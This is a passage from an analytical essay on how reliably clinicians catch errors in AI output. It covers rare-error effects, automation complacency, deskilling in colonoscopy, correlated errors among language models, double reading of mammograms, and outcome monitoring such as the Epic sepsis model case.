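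Newer models make fewer errors, but published error rates need careful reading. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the model's performance. If the rate is per answer, a reviewer reading 50 answers would encounter about two hallucinations at 4.2% and one at 2%. Neither figure measures how often the model hedged its false statements. The clinicians described above were mostly reviewing output from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the errors that remain in better models could be easier or harder to find.

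### An experiment that would isolate fluency

None of these experiments varied the quality of the prose while keeping its content the same, so none of them shows whether fluency itself makes errors harder to find. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* uses the phrase "fluency trap" for the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, but the correct and the faulty advice in that trial were both fluent. Fluency may well lower detection everywhere, but it does not explain why reviewers catch some fluent errors much more often than others. That seems to depend more on whether the reviewer already knows, or thinks to look for, the fact that contradicts the text.

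A better test would start with discharge summaries whose facts an independent panel had established. The researchers would put one error into some of them and prepare a polished and a rough version of every summary, with the same facts and errors and about the same length. Each doctor would see only one version of a given summary and would not know who or what had written it. If doctors flagged fewer wrong summaries and also fewer correct ones when the text was polished, polish had made them less suspicious. If they flagged fewer wrong summaries but just as many correct ones, polish had made the errors harder to tell apart from sound work.

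That design would miss the loss of clues, because the rough versions would be no more likely than the polished ones to contain errors. Another group of doctors would need summaries in which rough writing was more likely to contain errors, as it may be in human work. Further groups could see the same wrong conclusion with or without an explanation, in confident or hedged wording, or with the relevant passage from the patient's record beside each statement.

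To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 55%, the experiment would need about 170 reviews of wrong summaries in each style, and more if some doctors are much better than others. Forty doctors could provide 200 in each style if each read ten wrong summaries. If one summary in ten were wrong, each doctor would have to read 100 summaries. At a more realistic error rate of one in fifty, each would have to read 500.

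## Whether experiments show what experienced professionals catch at work

Researchers usually make errors common in their experiments because few doctors would volunteer to read 500 summaries to find ten errors. In the experiments with mammograms, heart sounds and seeded errors, the AI was wrong in 30% to 50% of the test cases. In the Kenyan clinics, by contrast, the panel found potentially harmful advice in about 8% of GPT-4o's responses and a major safety concern in 2.5%.

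The four views disagree about how far such experiments apply to ordinary work. People who trust the qualified professional can argue that experiments make doctors look worse than they are, because participants have never met the patient, can't ask a colleague and won't harm anyone if they are wrong. People who don't want safety to depend on someone noticing errors can argue that experiments make doctors look better than they are, because participants see errors constantly and know they are being tested.

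### Context, colleagues and the expectation of a test

Knowing the patient helps doctors catch some errors. In the emergency discharge trial, for example, doctors removed most of the unsupported statements about children in their care. Experiments with unfamiliar patients therefore probably understate how often doctors catch errors that contradict what they remember. They may understate detection of other errors only slightly, since the same doctors left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in place.

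Adding a colleague may improve error detection less than one would hope. Skitka's pairs of students missed about as many unreported events as students working alone. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a paper on people who classify images of blood cells, warns that people who all work with the same low rate of abnormal cells can come to make the same mistakes. Similarly, a second doctor who has used the same reliable software for months might overlook the same error as the first.

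Expecting a test, by contrast, may lead participants to catch more errors than they would at work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which some participants read beforehand that the AI could make errors. Afterwards, 93% of them reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Noticing at least one error is much easier than catching a particular one, so these figures don't show how much the share of errors caught rose. Still, anyone who signs up for a study of AI advice can guess that some of the advice will be bad, and that guess may work like a mild warning.

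### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely present, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by asking people to search displays for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% at the highest prevalence to 30% at the lowest.

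Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with a known cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload, under fictitious names. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

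| Share of cases with a target | Missed by Wolfe's participants | Missed by the radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 12% |
| 10% | 16% | not tested |
| 1% | 30% | 30% |

The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The radiologists read the cases in a clinic the first time and in a laboratory the second, and a busy clinic might produce more misses for reasons other than rarity. Still, the result counts against the expectation that real stakes make up for rarity. Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists missed more in the clinic, where they should have been more motivated because they thought they were examining real patients.

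According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), when targets are rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to give up the search sooner. Both could lower the hit rate. Demanding stronger evidence is often sensible. By the formula for β*, an overseer who moves from a laboratory where half the outputs are wrong to a hospital where one in a hundred is wrong should require evidence 99 times as strong before flagging an output. Giving up sooner is worse because it lowers sensitivity.

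In the clinic, the radiologists may have both raised their threshold for reporting cancer and become less able to tell cancers from other cases. Their false-positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. Combined with their hit rates, this gives a d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, of 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 in the clinic. If they had only raised their threshold, a fall in their hit rate to 70% would have come with a fall in their false-positive rate to about 10%. But there were only 50 cancers, so the apparent drop in d′ could be due to chance.

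These figures allow a guess at how much less often reviewers catch AI errors when the errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors in an experiment where half the outputs are wrong. If z(H) fell by as much as it did for Wolfe's participants, the reviewer would catch about 32% of errors when 10% of outputs are wrong and 17% when 1% are. With the radiologists' smaller drop, the reviewer would catch 26% when 1% are wrong. Reading an AI's report is a different task from searching a picture, so these numbers indicate only that the correction to experimental hit rates could be large. The correction would be smaller for a system like the one in Kenya, which gave harmful advice in 8% of its responses.

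A more accurate AI would still be safer for patients overall in this example, even though the reviewer contributes less as the AI improves. If the AI makes an error in one output in ten and the reviewer catches 32% of them, 68 errors in every 1,000 outputs get through. If it makes an error in one output in a hundred and the reviewer catches 17%, about eight get through.

Even where errors are fairly common, a particular kind may be very rare. In *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Stephen Mitroff describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A doctor who often corrects an AI's wrong doses might therefore still miss the one report in a thousand that describes the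 wrong patient.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect is hard to remove and notes that researchers have also found it in airport screeners and drivers. The size of the effect when professionals check current AI is unknown. None of the AI experiments described so far varied how often the same errors appeared. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* predicts that clinicians' reliance on an AI would rise by about eight percentage points as its accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, but this comes from a simulation, and errors are still quite common at 90% accuracy.

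### Long watches and steady machines

A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, but when someone monitors a running system, a sign of trouble may appear only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes these situations and uses "vigilance" only for experiments on brief signals. In such tasks, attention drifts and people miss signals they could easily have seen. In a 40-minute simulated drive, for example, people monitoring a partly automated car got worse at detecting hazards over time.

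Most of the medical experiments resemble the mammogram, since the doctor can review the AI's answer when ready. Vigilance matters more for AI agents, which take many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and should supervise the agents as they work. That may be right, but supervisors would then have to monitor continuously, and a short experiment would overstate how much they catch at the end of a shift.

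People also check less when a machine behaves the same way for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Their 40 participants flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions. They were supposed to notice any malfunction the automation missed. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures.

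A hospital's software will probably seem constant to its users for months. Job experience may not protect them from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

An experiment can also change the trust it is supposed to measure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how reliance on an aid develops with use and found that a failure affected users more strongly than good experience did. They also describe earlier experiments in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, usually without checking it properly. This tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail. A radiologist who is given 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms soon sees several failures, and is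 then probably more cautious for the rest of the experiment than they would be at work.

None of the studies described here measured this build-up of trust over months in professionals using current AI. The physicians in Pakistan worked with GPT-4o for 75 minutes. The closest evidence, which is weak, comes from the programming experiment, where one correct program seemed to be enough to restore trust.

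### The lumberjack dispute

The "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the claim that the more of a job a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Researchers call the machine's share of the job the degree of automation. This is fairly low for an aid that diagnoses a fault, higher for one that also recommends a repair, and higher still for one that carries out the repair. If the claim is true of professionals, experiments with simple advisory systems will understate the harm done by errors in AI that performs whole tasks.

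In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, Onnasch and colleagues found, as predicted, that higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with worse performance after the automation failed and a poorer grasp of the situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues concede in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

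The pattern doesn't hold in every experiment. When Manzey and colleagues tested 56 engineering students, only those with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control, but complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of the degree of automation. They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) with pilots whose aircraft had iced up. The pilots did worse with wrong information from an aid than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted that information. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

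Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Eight licensed crews used software that helped them follow procedures, with four degrees of automation starting from manual work. In each scenario the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a block valve, as at Three Mile Island, and to do so again when later disturbances reopened the relief system. Crews with more automation handled the stuck valve no worse and understood the situation better, and they did not report the difference in workload that the model predicts.

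The critics' most important objection is that the automation never failed. The valve stuck, but the software did not recommend a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues argue that a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of complex systems, disagreed on this point in an otherwise critical 2024 commentary, because many real automation problems begin in the equipment around the software.

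Endsley is right that such failures are common, but the objection is serious for unsignalled errors. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's later description, the software could not move to the next step while the valve was open. A halted procedure gives the crew a reason to look for a fault, so the experiment doesn't show whether a crew would notice if the software continued smoothly with the wrong step.

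Critics also dispute the measure of how well the crews understood the situation. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley adds that by the end a crew may have worked out what it had not understood at the time. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson say that the stuck valve was a recurring problem the operators had to follow throughout, and that interrupting them to ask questions could have disturbed their work.

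With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. Skraaning and Jamieson point to a reanalysis with two more scenarios, which they calculate had a 94% chance of detecting an effect. It found no significant difference in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is a good answer to the concern about sample size, although the 94% applies to an effect of a particular size, and the reanalysis could still have missed a smaller one.

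Endsley also doubted that a stuck valve would surprise a crew the second time. According to the rejoinder, crews varied widely in whether and when they thought of closing the block valve, so they had not simply learned the answer. The operators reported feeling more out of touch with the plant as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight, while Skraaning and Jamieson suspect it may reflect unfamiliar software.

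Endsley uses accidents as part of the evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. Endsley judged that pilots had lost track of what was happening in 58% of the 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected. This shows that experienced professionals are vulnerable, but not how often it happens, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which the pilots noticed the problem in time.

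The lumberjack effect is therefore plausible but unproven for professionals. There is some reason to fear that they will detect errors less reliably when AI does more of the work, but not enough evidence to say how much to adjust laboratory results for them. The simulator study weakens the common assumption that automation always leaves skilled operators with a poorer understanding of what they supervise.

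### Loss of practice

Experiments usually recruit people who learned their job without AI. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that matters in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and the unusual cases left to the person are often the hardest. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of supervisors would be relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never have.

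A study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer, seemed to show something similar happening within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight suspected growths. Afterwards the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

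Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, and several things changed along with the AI. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting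 for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Yet in a meta-analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites, AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. The workload or the mix of patients may have lowered detection in every examination that winter. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less attentive, and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

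A larger trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
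|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the adjusted result extends to a fall of about five points, so a large loss is unlikely but a moderate one is still possible.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Doctors who expect help most of the time may look less carefully on a day without it, but recover the habit of looking carefully after they stop using AI. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. It would still matter for unsignalled errors, because doctors who supervise AI keep using it and so would not recover the habit.

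*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes another reassuring study. Okumura and colleagues followed more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at one centre and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The team included developers of the AI, and ordinary experience over three years could have improved doctors' skills enough to hide a small loss from using it.

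These studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI, not whether they catch the AI's mistakes. Their unaided ability still matters because doctors have to find any growths the AI overlooks themselves. If that ability does fall with routine use of AI, experiments on doctors trained before AI will overstate what their successors catch. The evidence so far doesn't show a lasting fall in experienced doctors. It doesn't cover doctors who have used AI since their first examination, and Bainbridge was most worried about people in that position.

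### A field study with known errors

Experiments may overstate how often professionals catch errors at work, where errors are rarer and people have long been familiar with the system. For some errors, experiments may understate detection, because a doctor at work knows the patient. Combining guesses about the size of these effects would not give a reliable figure for any hospital. It would be better to measure detection at work, using the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues as a model.

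A hospital could collect scans that its AI had confidently misread, as a later biopsy or operation showed. It would add these to the normal workload under fictitious names, along with scans the AI had read correctly, and attach the AI's original outputs. Real errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Some doctors, chosen at random, would read each scan without the AI's output to provide an unaided baseline for the same cases. Months later, other doctors would read all the scans in a laboratory session with half the outputs wrong. The difference between the share of AI errors doctors caught at work and the share they caught in the laboratory would show how far to adjust other laboratory results.

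The inserted cases must not affect anyone's care. In the mammogram study, the researchers blocked these cases from official interpretation, and a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on an inserted case learned at that moment that it was part of the study. The radiologists had agreed beforehand to take part, but knowing that a test might come at some point in nine months probably affects people less than knowing they are taking one now.

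The study would need about 93 readings of wrong outputs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of errors caught from 50% in the laboratory to 30% at work. It would need more if doctors differ a lot in how many errors they catch. If one output in 100 contained an inserted error, the doctors would have to read 9,300 outputs at work, which would take a department that read 50 a day about six months.

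This design works for radiologists and pathologists, who often never meet the patient. A family doctor would notice an invented patient, and planting bad advice in a real patient's record would be dangerous. For family doctors, an independent panel could instead review a random sample of the AI's ordinary advice, as the physicians in Kenya did, then check how the doctors responded to each wrong recommendation and how often they rejected sound ones. If 8% of the advice were wrong, the panel would have to review about 1,200 cases to find 93 errors. Repeating the review with the same doctors a year later would show whether they were catching fewer errors.

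## Where an independent check on an AI's judgement can come from

An aircraft or a reactor can check one sensor against another because several instruments can measure height or pressure at once. Clinicians often have no second measurement to check a diagnosis or treatment plan against when they make the decision. The third question on which the four views disagree is where an independent check can come from. The view that safety should not depend on noticing the error is of little use to a clinic unless its supporters can name such a check. A hospital could look for one in another AI model, another person, or its patients' later outcomes.

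### Asking a second model

A hospital could run two models on every case and look closely only where they disagree. (The traffic-light trial used a version of this idea, with three models rating each recommendation.) This works well only if the models err on different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers are wrong together:

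$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases.

Suppose two models label 1,000 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, and each gets 100 wrong. Because there are only two labels, the models agree whenever both are wrong, so nobody reviews those recordings.

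| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | First model's errors that a disagreement exposes | Disagreements to settle | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | about 33 | about 67 | 135 | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 108 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Recent measurements fall mostly between the two middle rows. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same factual statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 current models from nine developers and found 0.38 on hard questions and 0.46 on an easier mix. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and converted this into a number of independent votes:

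$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With nine models and a correlation of ρ = 0.39 between them, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of the panel's unanimous errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed about these sentences.

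Choosing a second model from a different company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. This is consistent with the formula, in which joint errors depend on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than a more different one. However, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

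Models can also agree on wrong answers to professional questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 radiology questions to teams of three models. On average, all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer.

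Asking the same model several times is an even weaker check. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical system that samples eight answers from one small model. All eight agreed immediately on 746 exam questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%).

A diagnosis is more likely to be right when two AI models agree on it. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) calls agreement between GPT-4 and Claude 3 "a robust validation signal", because the agreed diagnoses were right in 91.3% of cases in one dataset and 77.6% in another. But at 77.6%, a doctor who stopped checking whenever the models agreed would accept a wrong diagnosis more than one time in five.

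Two models that agree may share an error. To find some of these errors, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and a reviewer can prove this without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. The method can't expose an error that both models hold consistently.

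Wang and colleagues had the system search for evidence against its own unanimous answer and then answer again. The system changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but the system kept most of its wrong answers.

### A second reader who has not seen the answer

People seem to differ more from models than models differ from one another. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the right diagnosis out of its list of five, an individual physician had included it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Two models were also more likely than a physician and a model to put the same wrong diagnosis first.

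Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and doctors may also fail on the cases that a better model gets wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that in eight of 150 primary-care cases, all five AI systems studied got the leading diagnosis wrong. In seven of those eight, so did every physician who assessed the case. Eight cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a second person will not always catch the error.

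*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital measure this overlap before it adopts a model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of past cases without help, the model would diagnose the same cases, and the hospital would count how often both were wrong. In the paper's invented example, clinicians err in 9.5% of 1,000 cases, the model errs in 7.5%, and both err in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in only 0.7%. By the formula above, a correlation of only 0.1 accounts for this doubling.

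The audit needs many cases because joint errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. But even if they were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing that the rate is within this limit, and an audit of 20,000 cases only a 60% chance. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

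Any independence the audit finds can disappear once the doctor and the model see each other's answers. In a check by Everett and colleagues of the AI in their trial, its own list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received the physician's answers along with the case, and in 3% when it received the case alone. Each group had only 29 cases, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

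Many breast-screening programmes already have their readers work separately. In blinded double reading, neither reader knows the other's verdict. In Germany, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then settle the case, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

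A reader may miss what the AI missed because the case is hard, or because the AI's answer changed the reader's judgement. Hiding the AI's answer from the reader removes only the second cause, but its effect can be large, as the experiment with sham AI results on chest films showed. Blinding also produces two recorded verdicts, and if they differ, the difference shows that something is wrong. In sequential review, a second reader can have a doubt and drop it without recording it.

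The doctors in the heart-sound experiment who answered first also formed a blind judgement, which did not help them, but they could privately abandon it after seeing the label. Under double reading, the first verdict stands and any disagreement goes to someone else. Amoei and colleagues recommend the same rule for doctors and language models, with an independent second clinician taking every case on which the doctor and the model disagree.

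### Replacing one of two mammogram readers

The best evidence on using AI as one of two readers comes from mammography. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists could not see the AI's results when they read the images, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing one radiologist with Google's system on mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In the simulation, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%.

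Blinding radiologists to the AI's findings may not be essential for a good overall result. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, the AI assigned most mammograms to be read by only one radiologist, who could see its findings. The radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. These totals don't show whether radiologists overlooked more of the cancers that the AI missed, because a good AI can raise the number found even if they did.

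When independent readings disagree, someone has to choose between them. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* replaced the second reader with AI in past screening records from 50,000 British women, then had 22 readers arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it. The result was no worse than with two human readers, within a five-point margin. But the arbitrators overruled the AI on some women whom it had correctly flagged for recall and the first reader had wrongly cleared. Their cancers were found before or at the next screening round. Another test, such as an ultrasound scan, might have settled more of these cases than a further opinion on the same images.

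Double reading suits mammograms because each reader makes a simple decision about whether to recall the woman. Written advice is harder to compare. To tell which diagnoses agreed, Zöller and colleagues had to reduce 63,732 different wordings to 18,130 medical concepts. Two treatment plans will nearly always differ somewhere, and a hospital would have to decide which differences matter. It would also have to pay for a second clinician to start from scratch, which uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save. That may be worthwhile for decisions that are dangerous to get wrong, or for a random sample of the rest.

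### Pooling outcomes across an organisation

Patients' later outcomes are the most independent evidence. For example, an operation shows whether a valve leaks, regardless of what the software reported or the doctor believed. This evidence usually comes too late to correct the original decision, but enough outcomes can reveal a malfunction before it affects many more patients. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice malfunctions than doctors treating patients under time pressure, though their experiment did not test this.

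The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 80%. The hospital wants a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of cases with known outcomes it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

A doctor who learns three outcomes a week needs 23 weeks to collect 69. Fifty such doctors who pool their outcomes need about half a week. More reliable systems take longer to check. If accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, errors double, as in the first example, but the test needs about 390 outcomes. The single doctor would need two and a half years to collect that many, and the fifty would need less than three weeks.

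This formula is for a single planned test. A hospital that repeated the test every half-week would get a false alarm about every ten weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a stricter limit, usually set with a control chart, a tool factories have used since the 1920s. The hospital plots the number of errors each week and investigates when the number passes a limit, often three standard deviations above normal. With 150 known outcomes a week and 90% accuracy, it would expect 15 errors and investigate at 27 or more. Chance alone would produce that many about once in ten years. If accuracy fell to 80%, the chart would have about a three in four chance of raising an alarm in the first week.

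A slower decline could stay under the limit for many weeks. A cumulative-sum chart deals with this by keeping a running score, S, that never drops below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t)$$

A running score can be used to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Each wrong output adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to the score and each correct one subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, so one error offsets about six correct outputs. The score keeps falling back towards zero while accuracy is 90%, but at 80% it tends to climb until it passes the alarm level.

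Drift tests compare the system's recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones, so they don't need outcomes. Suppose the heart-sound software normally labels 20% of 1,000 weekly recordings as abnormal, and a new microphone hides enough murmurs to reduce this to 15%. That is 50 fewer abnormal labels, or about four standard deviations, so the hospital could notice within a week. It would still have to find out whether the microphone or healthier patients had caused the drop. The test would also miss a malfunction in which new false alarms replaced the missed murmurs one for one. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, the data had shifted enough from the earlier study that the team had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

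### What pooled outcomes miss

Hospitals often lack the outcomes they need most. A patient labelled "abnormal" gets an ultrasound scan, while a patient labelled "normal" goes home, so the hospital learns about false alarms but not missed murmurs. To correct this, it would have to scan a random sample of the patients labelled normal. Outcomes can also take years to appear. The British study of Google's system followed women for 39 months to find the cancers that screening had missed.

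The AI's advice can also change the outcomes used to check it. A warning that leads to early antibiotics may be recorded as a false alarm if the patient never becomes seriously ill. A wrong diagnosis may be recorded as correct if a doctor accepts it and nobody questions it.

Patients also come to harm before the alarm. If each of the fifty doctors uses the system for 40 patients a week but learns the outcomes of only three of them, the system will have handled about 920 patients by the time the doctors have 69 outcomes between them. It will have made 92 more errors than it would have at 90% accuracy. If each outcome takes four weeks to arrive, that adds another 800 errors. Pooling still helps a lot, because fifty doctors who each waited for 69 outcomes of their own would see about 4,600 extra errors between them, even with no delay.

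### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals used a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. It was supplied by Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's warnings with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays and found it less accurate than its users had reason to believe.

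The researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected by chance. At the threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

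A doctor on the ward could hardly have worked out that the model was missing patients with sepsis. Nothing appeared on the screen when it missed one, and staff often recognised and treated the sepsis themselves. A control chart with a baseline from the model's first months in the hospital would not have helped either, because such charts detect change, and the model may have performed poorly from the start. The hospital needed to compare the model's predictions with known outcomes before relying on it.

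In a later study at Michigan, Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model did little better than chance once they left out predictions made after doctors had begun testing for or treating sepsis. The records the model used included those orders, so some of its apparent accuracy may have come from the doctors' own suspicions. A check that draws on the doctor's judgement can't be relied on to catch what the doctor has missed.

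### What hospitals and regulators ask for

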